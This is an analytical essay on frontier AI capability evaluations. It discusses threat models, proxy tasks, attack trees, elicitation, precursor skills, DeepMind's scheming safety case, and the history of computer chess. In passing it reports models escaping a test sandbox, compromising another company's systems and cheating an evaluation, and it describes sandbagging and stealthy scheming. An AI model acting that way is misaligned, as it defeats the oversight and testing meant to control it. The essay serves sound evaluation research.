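# Capability evaluations based on human methods, and the AI routes they may miss

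## What does a capability evaluation measure?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, rather than what it tends to do. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to learn whether a model could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could cause comparable damage on its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that most of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for strong new safeguards. Companies compare evaluation results with these thresholds to see whether a model has crossed them and needs those safeguards.

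Designers can't test for such abilities by letting a model do the harm, so they tend to start with how a human expert would reach the harmful goal and check whether the model can perform the steps. A route is any sequence of steps that reaches a goal. The planned route is the one the designers had in mind, and an unplanned route is any other, including those experts already know. Do tests that follow planned routes underestimate AI systems that can reach the same goal by an unplanned one? If so, what can a decision to release a model be based on?

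### From threat model to decision

A capability evaluation usually starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and with what help from AI. The rest of the evaluation depends on who that person is. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for testing models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, leaves out people with medium or high skill, because they already know enough to plan an attack and would inflate the measured effect of the AI. It also leaves out people with no technical training, because they could not act on a model's advice. It makes these exclusions because most safety frameworks exist to catch models that enable people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat.

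Designers then break the harm into steps and look for bottlenecks, the steps they think stop most people who attempt the route, because help with an easy step changes little. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The same model can therefore pose very different risks when used by a novice and when used by a state weapons program, which already has the staff, materials and laboratories the novice lacks.

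For each bottleneck, designers use a proxy task, which is a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the dangerous one. Examples include a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology and a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxies does not always predict what happens in real settings, and proposes that researchers measure how similar a proxy is to the task of concern. Before anyone extends a finding to less similar tasks, the proxy would have to predict results on similar ones, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. An R² of 0.25 means that the prediction accounts for a quarter of the variation in data not used to fit it. This is a modest threshold, and a proxy that meets it may still not be a step that an attacker must complete.

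Evaluators then set a threshold, the level at which the ability counts as dangerous. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google analyzes the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines its critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which a model should trigger before it reaches a critical level between two full assessments.

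Testers then try to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training or extra computing time, which is called elicitation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts who play the attacker, and uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how people do a task with and without AI help. Uplift studies come closest to the question in most threat models, but their results depend on who takes part, how long they get and what the task is. CSIS cites two biology studies that show how much the task matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, help from mid-2025 models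 made no significant difference to whether people completed multi-stage work.

The last step is a decision based on the result. Under Google's rule, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, while a model that reaches a misuse level needs safeguards that reduce the remaining risk. A low result can thus clear a model without any special safeguards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the inference behind this practice at Google DeepMind: if the company's own testers cannot cause proxy harm with a model, an outsider will not be able to cause actual harm. They call the argument naive as it stands, because a determined attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. The attacker, or the model, might also try something that never occurred to the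 testers.

### A worked example from cybersecurity

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through one example from the decision to the threshold. They work at Pattern Labs, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI. In their example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it would let software developers without security expertise attack critical infrastructure.

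They start with the decision that the test results will inform. Experts will read the results and advise the decision maker, who is concerned only with the next year and with infrastructure in their jurisdiction. These limits rule out some scenarios. For example, a state without nuclear plants doesn't need a scenario about them. The threat model then narrows to insiders, specifically developers who work at the facilities they might attack.

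That choice determines which abilities are worth testing. Gekker and colleagues look for abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate at much larger scale. An insider can already program and knows the site, so general programming skill and researching the target from outside aren't worth testing. The insider probably lacks skill in lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to other, more important ones on the same network while still being able to run malicious code.

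The setting also determines the threshold. Code that ordinary security products would catch at once is unlikely to do damage in a monitored network. The example therefore sets the threshold at a system whose code moves through the network and causes damage 10% of the time, which testers can check against the security products that the facilities use or will soon use. The 10% is a working assumption, and another decision maker could choose a different number. Gekker and colleagues care more that the threshold is convenient to measure, that crossing it makes the threat more likely, and that experts can agree on whether a model has crossed it. They want disputes over the threshold settled while the test is still being designed.

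This procedure is sensible, and each narrowing makes the test more precise, but each also relies on assumptions about how a human insider would do the job. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that most threat models require several capabilities or contain multiple paths to harm, but still advise focusing on a few measurable capabilities. If a system could cause the same damage without lateral movement, this test would not detect that.

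### Where human practice enters

An evaluation's reliance on human methods is most obvious in its list of steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) takes its steps from two standard security tools. One is Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of an attack, which runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and the other is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The Google DeepMind team also analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and condensed them into seven typical attack patterns. Even these attempts largely reflect human methods, because they show what human attackers thought of asking a model to do, which was mostly work they would otherwise have done themselves.

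Rodriguez and colleagues also give the clearest account of how evaluators choose bottlenecks. They picked thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onward and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat them. For each phase, the experts estimated the direct expenses and the days of work a median-skilled Google specialist would need without AI tools. The team converted the days to money and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. Weaponization, the preparation of the attack tools, averaged about 36%. To avoid copying the mistakes of past attackers, the experts also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated adversary would need. This corrects for waste within a phase, but it doesn't show what an attack with different phases would cost, or whether a phase that is expensive when people do it is also expensive when a model does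 it.

Once evaluators have a list of steps, they can give partial credit for completing some of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed 22 of them on average. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser score for the same range, with the steps grouped into nine milestones. Partial credit is useful because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, a model that gets 90% of a procedure right and fails at the end scores zero on a pass/fail test, yet it might be of great use to a person who can do the rest. But these scores measure progress only along the listed steps, not how far a model has got towards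 the goal by another route.

Evaluators also measure difficulty in human time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for AI companies that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It contains a typical threshold, under which a model reaches the cyber risk tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The tier is meant to mark the point at which automated attacks would cost no more than hiring experts to do the same work. METR offers the template as an example, not necessarily as its ideal framework.

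In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the remaining times were expert estimates. From these times AISI calculates a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI acknowledges that the measure is inexact, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard. It keeps human times because it considers them more objective than the alternatives. The set has few long tasks. Only six took eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

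Other difficulty scales refer to people more loosely. AISI sorts its narrower cyber tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" (someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge) to "expert".

Finally, evaluators compare models' scores with those of people. For its chemistry and biology question sets, AISI uses baselines from people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% and 38% respectively, and it reports that frontier models have far surpassed the biologists. Human judgment can also define what counts as new. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats the creation of novel or expert-level attacks as one element of a risk threshold, and describes these as strategies "that a skilled human attacker would recognize as effective". A strategy that worked but looked wrong to an expert would not fit this description well. The proposal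 also includes a separate element for major departures from conventional tactics, which may better cover such a strategy.

### Why evaluators work from human cases

Designers base evaluations on human cases mainly because they have little else to go on. Until very recently, people carried out every serious cyberattack and ran every weapons program, so their cases are almost the only record of how such harms come about. A designer who ignored that record would have to invent routes, with no obvious way to tell which were plausible. Using human cases also makes the results useful to other people. If an evaluation finds that a model is good at one phase of an attack, defenders can use that finding to decide where to spend money, which was one of the main aims of Rodriguez and colleagues.

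Tests must also be repeatable so that people can compare models or check a company's account of its own. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* calls for clear design, scoring and difficulty, ideally open to outside inspection. This is much easier to achieve with fixed tasks and known steps than with an open search for anything harmful a model might do, but it makes the tests less realistic. Gekker and colleagues describe a dilemma over internet access. A model with access may look up a known weakness, so the test does not show whether it could find a new one, while a model without access faces conditions that few real attackers face.

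A full test may also be unsafe or illegal. Evaluators cannot release a pathogen or attack a working power grid to check whether the model's advice works. CSIS adds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after recent containment failures they should not try. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

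### Misuse and harm by an AI acting on its own

These methods developed around misuse, which Shah and colleagues define as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. They contrast it with misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Comparing a model with human abilities makes sense for misuse because the threat model includes a person with a certain amount of skill, time and money, and evaluators want to know how much of what that person lacks the model can provide. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole framework this way. It defines dangerous capability as the ability to advance an adversary along a "misuse path", and leaves long-running autonomous behavior out of scope.

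When an AI acts on its own, there is no such person to measure against, and there are very few past cases. Companies have responded by setting separate levels in their frameworks. Google tracks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to get around basic oversight, and its description doesn't mention a human expert. METR's template has a separate tier for sabotage inside an AI company, because sabotage may require different abilities from those needed to automate AI research or cyberattacks. But the template's tier for automating AI research still depends on projects that take human experts at least eight hours.

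The two kinds of harm differ in who has the bad intent, but even when the user has it, the AI can choose the steps. A malicious user can name a goal and leave the rest to an AI agent, a model that plans and acts through software tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy institute RAND, shows how quickly this has become practical. In RAND's experiments, novices and technically trained participants found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and chatbots running the frontier models of August 2025. With newer agents, people without cyber expertise can solve all of them. This is still misuse, but the user no longer needs to know the route, and the model may take a different one from a human expert.

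## When does a failed test show that a system cannot do something?

When an AI model can choose its own steps, its result on a test of steps chosen by someone else is harder to interpret. If the model passes, it can do what the test asked, unless it cheated or the scoring was wrong. To conclude from a failure that the model cannot reach the goal, evaluators would have to show that every route to the goal includes something the model failed at, and they can check only the routes they know about.

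### Alternatives and required steps

Schneier (1999), a computer security specialist, explains this logic in *Attack Trees* using a safe. An attacker can open it by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal, or installing the safe badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough. Other actions only work together. To overhear the combination, for example, the attacker must get the owner to say it aloud and also be listening. Schneier marks each basic action as possible or impossible, then uses these marks to work out whether the goal is possible. A goal that can be reached in several ways is possible if at least one of them is, while a goal that requires several steps is possible only if all of them are.

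A harm that evaluators test for may be reachable by several routes, each of which needs all of its steps. A model that can't do one step can't complete any route containing it, but the other routes stay open. To rule out the harm, the model has to fail at least one step in every route. A single failure could be enough if all the routes shared that step, as they might in biology if every route needs physical laboratory work. Otherwise evaluators have to find a failure on each route, which they can't do for a route they haven't thought of.

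Leaving a route out of the diagram can only make the goal look harder or more expensive to reach than it is. Schneier adds up the costs of required steps, but gives a group of alternatives the cost of the cheapest one. Reaching the goal therefore costs as much as the cheapest route, which may be missing from the diagram.

People can also concentrate on the wrong route even when they know about the others. Schneier's second example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users tended to worry about the length of its encryption keys, although there were many easier ways to read someone's messages than breaking the encryption. Schneier advises passing the diagram to other people to add to, over several months if necessary, though he accepts that an attack may still be missing.

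Passing a separate test of each step doesn't quite prove that a model can complete the route either. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested language models on pairs of simple skills, such as operations on digits and edits to records. Models that performed each skill well alone, and both accurately in sequence, could still fail when one request called for both. This matters less for an agent that can take the steps one at a time.

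### A worked example

An invented example shows how much a failed test should reassure a decision maker. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can reach a goal by the planned route, and a 5% chance that it can reach the same goal by some other route. Assume for now that the two abilities are independent, so having one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Of the models that can use the planned route, 95% pass the test, and no other models pass.

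Suppose 1,000 such models are tested and 200 of them can do the planned route. Of those 200, 190 pass and 10 fail. The other 800 all fail, which makes 810 failures. The 10 missed models can reach the goal, and so can 5% of the 800, or 40 models, by another route. That means 50 of the 810 models that failed, or 6.2%, are dangerous.

Before the test, the chance that the model could reach the goal was 24%, because 240 of the 1,000 models had at least one route. Failing the test lowers that chance to about 6%, but the test could not have found 40 of the 50 dangerous models that remain. If evaluators improve the test until it detects 99% of models that can do the planned route, it misses 2 of those models instead of 10. That leaves 42 dangerous models among 802 failures, so the risk falls by only about one percentage point, to 5.2%.

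The general formula is short. Let *p* be the chance that the model can do the planned route, *d* the share of such models that the test detects, and *r* the chance that another route is open to a model that cannot do the planned one. Then:

chance of reaching the goal after a failure = [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*] / (1 − *pd*)

With perfect detection, *d* is 1 and the risk is *r*. Improving the test of the planned route cannot lower the risk below *r*.

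Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a model that can do the planned route is probably more capable in general and so more likely to manage another route. Suppose the other route is open to 20% of models that can do the planned route and 1.25% of those that can't, which keeps the overall chance at 5% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25%). The 810 failures still include 10 missed models, but only 10 others now have another route, for a total of 20 in 810, or about 2.5%.

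The relationship between the two abilities could also be more extreme in either direction:

| Who can do the other route (5% of all models in each case) | Risk after a failure, 95% detection | Risk after a failure, 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Only models that can do the planned route | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 20% of models that can do the planned route, 1.25% of those that can't | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% of both groups (independent) | 6.2% | 5.2% |
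| Only models that can't do the planned route | 7.4% | 6.5% |

The starting figure of 5% matters at least as much. If the chance of another route were 20%, and still independent, the risk after a failure would be 21%. Two people can therefore agree about how good a test is, see the same failure and still disagree about the model, because they differ on how likely unplanned routes are and how strongly the abilities are correlated.

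### Do abilities go together?

Scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, suggest that a model that does badly at one kind of task will usually do badly at others, which is a reason to take a failure seriously. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding.

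Some of this agreement arises because the models differ in age. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, because the newer one is better at nearly everything. Release decisions usually concern new models, so the correlation among recent models is more relevant, and it may be weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Abilities may be becoming less correlated as models specialize, but as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few to confirm it.

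A more basic problem with using any of these figures to estimate *r* is that people chose all the tasks in these benchmarks. The correlations therefore show how well performance on one task people thought of predicts performance on another. They make it more plausible that a model that fails the planned route will fail elsewhere, but they don't measure performance on a route nobody has listed.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

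Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what has to be true before a failed test can support a claim of safety. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. (They propose that regulators require developers to try.)

The first assumption is that threat modeling is complete, meaning that evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, including ways that an AI might find but people would easily miss. The proxy tasks must also be valid. Barnett and Thiergart consider a proxy valid if a model cannot do the dangerous task unless it can do the proxy. An "unanticipated alternative path" to the dangerous task would make the proxy invalid. Elicitation must be adequate as well, or the model may fail a test of something it can do. Finally, developers who want to forecast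 the abilities of future models assume that a dangerous ability has necessary precursors, and that these will appear early enough to give a warning.

In the worked example, the proxy doesn't meet Barnett and Thiergart's very strict standard, because some models can reach the goal without the planned route. A failed test still lowers the estimated risk from 24% to 6.2%, which might be enough for a minor harm but is far from enough for a catastrophic one. The standard is strict because Barnett and Thiergart have catastrophes in mind, but a test that falls short of it can still be very useful.

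Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for an AI acting on its own. Their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that evaluators assessing misuse need to be better than the likely attackers at finding harmful uses and getting the model to perform, but don't need to find everything it could do. Evaluators may have real advantages, including versions of the model without safety training and the option to fine-tune it (train it further for the dangerous task). These advantages count for less against a state with its own experts, and most of them disappear if someone leaks or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can outdo attackers in principle, but they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important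 threats or fail to bring out a model's full ability.

An autonomous AI need not work the way a human attacker would. It might notice routes that people don't, and might use them without being good at the proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data could identify biological threats that humans miss. A misaligned system might also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning may counter sandbagging when trainers have examples of the skill being tested, but they have no examples of methods that people haven't discovered.

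When a malicious user lets an agent choose the steps, evaluators have to anticipate the methods the agent might find as well as those the user might think of. Having access to the same model helps evaluators do this, as long as their tests leave it free to look for other methods.

### Precursor capabilities

Developers can't test a future model directly, so they look for precursors in current ones. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, propose that developers break each dangerous capability down into precursors, or "early warning shots", that appear well before a red line. Each precursor would be rated on a scale by how close it is to the final capability. Developers would report precursors to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests revealed them, before deployment, and security around the information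 would tighten as models approached the red line.

A warning system like this only needs precursors to come first most of the time. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines them more strictly, as "but for" skills without which a given action is impossible. The same assumption of necessity causes problems for proxy tasks, because a skill that is essential to the planned route may be irrelevant to another.

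Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways in which the warning could fail. The dangerous capability might follow the precursor so quickly that both appear between two evaluations. Something else, such as a better training method, might produce both at once. The dangerous capability could also appear without the expected precursor if a model reached it by an unplanned route. They accept that some orderings are predictable. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that no one has a good method for establishing which orderings are reliable.

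There is now some direct evidence about the order in which models acquire skills, at least for simple ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when models from several families learned basic skills during training, and when they learned composite tasks built from those skills. The order was largely consistent, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 between model families. But there were 19 cases in which a composite task emerged before one of its components, and three in which it emerged before both. All three involved the same component, a task about first letters. These tasks are very different from cyberattacks or weapons development, but the results are consistent with treating precursor skills as useful warnings without taking their absence as proof that the larger ability is missing.

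### A safety case that rests on two abilities

Google DeepMind has published an argument of this kind as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, an AI would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If every route to such harm requires both, lacking either one is enough to rule it out.

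*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. They praised its clarity and the quality of its tests, then looked for routes to severe harm that didn't need the two abilities.

They used past accidents to examine stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents resulted from access to a sensitive system and the failure of ordinary controls, without any skilled concealment.

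The CrowdStrike case is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's losses don't reach the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. Both cases were accidents, and an AI that caused harm on purpose might have to hide its intentions to get a bad change approved. Still, it's hard to see why that would always take the stealth of the best humans. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind supported this premise only with a short analogy to the oversight of employees. They could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it deployed the model or had written it only as research.

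None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm. The reviewers object to the claim that every route to severe harm needs stealth, so their objection would apply even if the proxy tests had measured stealth perfectly.

### Missed routes and poor elicitation

A model can also fail a test of a route it is able to complete. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). When elicitation is poor, the test doesn't bring out an ability the model has. In the worked example, this lowers the detection rate, *d*, whereas a missed route affects *r*.

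A case from 2024 shows how much elicitation can affect a score. That year Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In one part, models had to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data than its allotted memory can hold. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, scored 5%. It had the program's code but no tools, and it was told to give only an answer, without showing its reasoning.

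Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought that this made the task unrealistically difficult. They let the same model reason at length, run code, examine the program as it ran and check its solutions automatically. Its score rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with ten attempts. Extra attempts alone would not have achieved this. Under the original prompt, 20 attempts brought the score only to 20%, all of it from partial solutions. (Because the test gives partial credit, these percentages are average scores. Barnett and Thiergart, who cite the case, describe them as the share of flaws the model could exploit.)

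Even the improved setup did not tell the model that it had to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so to the prompt, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 26% to as much as 72% over 20 attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude from the GPT-4 Turbo case that tests can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

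That conclusion is fair, but the case does not show that tests based on human methods miss AI routes, because GPT-4 Turbo did better with tools that Glazunov and Brand deliberately modeled on the way human researchers work. They noted that this might not be the best way for a language model to solve the task, and chose it partly because it let them check whether the approach was sound.

The same study did find an unplanned route in another test, which asked models to crash a program. Some of the programs had an unintended solution that was much easier than the intended one. With the new tools and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% before Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut and 55% afterwards. They could see the shortcut because the test counted any crash as a success. A test that gave credit only for the intended steps would have recorded those solutions as failures.

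Better tools, clearer prompts and more attempts can fix poor elicitation, but they won't reveal a missed route if the test scores only the planned steps. To find one, evaluators have to test something other than those steps, or give the model the goal and let it choose how to get there.

The scores are now out of date. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. By June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had spent months writing about what models could do with software flaws unknown to the software's maintainers.

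### Does the argument prove too much?

No test covers routes that its designers haven't thought of, but this alone doesn't make an AI system's failure on a test worthless as evidence. The safety analysis of a nuclear power plant has the same limit, and few people would call it worthless.

Nuclear engineers call this problem completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates omissions that analysts know about from those they don't. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how likely various accidents are.) If a plant has no earthquake analysis, for example, analysts can add one or make a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show that the missing risk is small. They can't do that for a risk nobody has recognized,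 so the guidance doesn't base decisions on the risk assessment alone. It also relies on other methods, such as safety margins, and recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

The argument about unplanned routes supports a similar conclusion for AI. It doesn't show that models have hidden abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the incomplete coverage of evaluations in general is a reason to test more, but does not demonstrate that an unobserved capability exists. Anyone who claims that *r* is large, or that it is close to zero, needs evidence.

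However, there are two reasons to worry more about AI than about reactors. Unlike a reactor, a capable agent may look for ways around a defense in pursuit of a goal, as attackers do, so an unlisted route is more likely to matter. AI evaluators also have less experience to draw on. Some of the numerical criteria in the NRC guidance come from work on operating reactors, whereas AI evaluators regularly face new models with different abilities. Barnett and Thiergart add that models may become dangerous before there have been many generations from which to build a track record.

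*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst cases. As examples, it cites 2025 reports in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI warned that evaluations of their own models could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities.

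## What does the history of computer chess show?

The risk that remains after a system fails a test depends on how likely the system is to reach the goal by another route. In chess, a well-documented case, machines reached master-level play by another route. Some of the people best placed to judge had expected that a machine would have to think like a master to play as well as one, and their predictions can be compared with what happened.

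### What people expected

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought programs that could beat anyone might one day exist, but that they would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one of them might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows for hindsight.

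Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and an electrical engineer, tried to build a program that worked the way a master does. According to Google Arts & Culture, he wanted an "electronic grandmaster" that would use general principles to decide which moves to consider. This was also practical, because early Soviet computers were too slow to examine everything. Reznitsky and Chudakoff wrote in 1990 that his program, PIONEER, was meant to follow masters' techniques for scoring positions, ordering moves and deciding which lines to drop. It organized pieces into groups with goals and worked out the paths the pieces could take to reach those goals.

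Botvinnik's program, PIONEER, fell short. In a note added to *Computers in chess*, his book about the method, he admitted that the program had not advanced much since he wrote the book. He blamed the difficulty of the problem, mathematicians who lost interest as the work dragged on, and above all a lack of computer time. PIONEER's failure therefore leaves open whether machines could have played chess by human methods.

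Others were too optimistic. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

### Deep Blue: search and a scoring function

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by searching a tree that starts from the current position and branches into every legal move, then every reply, and so on. The tree grows too fast for a computer to follow most lines to the end of the game, so Deep Blue stopped at some depth and scored the positions it had reached.

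Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain the scoring in Stockfish, a later program with a very similar design. People choose features of a position that matter, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, and each feature gets a weight. If φ(*s*) is the list of feature values in position *s*, and *w* is the list of weights, the score is:

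*v*(*s*, *w*) = φ(*s*)ᵀ*w*

The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. This score is unreliable halfway through an exchange of pieces, so the program plays out any unresolved captures first.

It then works back up the tree, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +1 and +3 to White. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +1. After B, the first reply the program examines leads to a position worth −2. Black can therefore hold White to −2 or less, which makes B worse than A, and the program can skip the other replies to B. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning.

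Deep Blue combined this method with great speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a strong chess computer of the early 1980s, ran about a thousand times faster. Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second, compared with two for Kasparov.

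Deep Blue still relied on human ideas about what makes a position good, but it applied them to far more positions than a person could consider. Silver and colleagues note that grandmasters helped design the features in programs of this type.

### AlphaZero: a learned evaluation

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, did not use the grandmasters' features. It started with the rules of chess and random play, and learned by playing against itself.

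AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, *p*, and the other is an estimate of the final result, *v*, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win. A search then explores continuations from the position, favoring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has not yet tried much. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess because they take later moves into account. AlphaZero uses π to choose its move and plays on until the game ends with a result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

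*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes errors in the network's prediction of the result, and the second penalizes differences between its move predictions and the search's move choices. The third penalizes very large values of the network's parameters, θ. The adjusted network plays the next games, which tend to be a little better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. Silver and colleagues then had the fully trained program play 100 games against Stockfish, with one minute per move.

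| Player | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1997 | 2 | Lost to Deep Blue, 2.5–3.5 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |
| Stockfish, 2017 | 70 million | 0 wins, 72 draws and 28 losses against AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 80,000 | 28 wins, 72 draws and 0 losses against Stockfish |

AlphaZero searched almost 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish because its network directed it to the most promising lines. Silver and colleagues call this approach arguably more "human-like", although AlphaZero still searched about 40,000 times as many positions per second as Kasparov considered. Botvinnik had also wanted a selective search, but he tried to write down how masters select moves, whereas AlphaZero learned its own way of selecting them.

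The same design also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and none could talk about poetry, so AlphaZero was not general in Hofstadter's sense.

### How foreign is AlphaZero's chess?

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use. They took positions from an archive of human games and calculated each concept's value in each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others, such as king safety, came from Stockfish's scoring function. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from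 activity inside the network, and tested it on 30,000 other positions.

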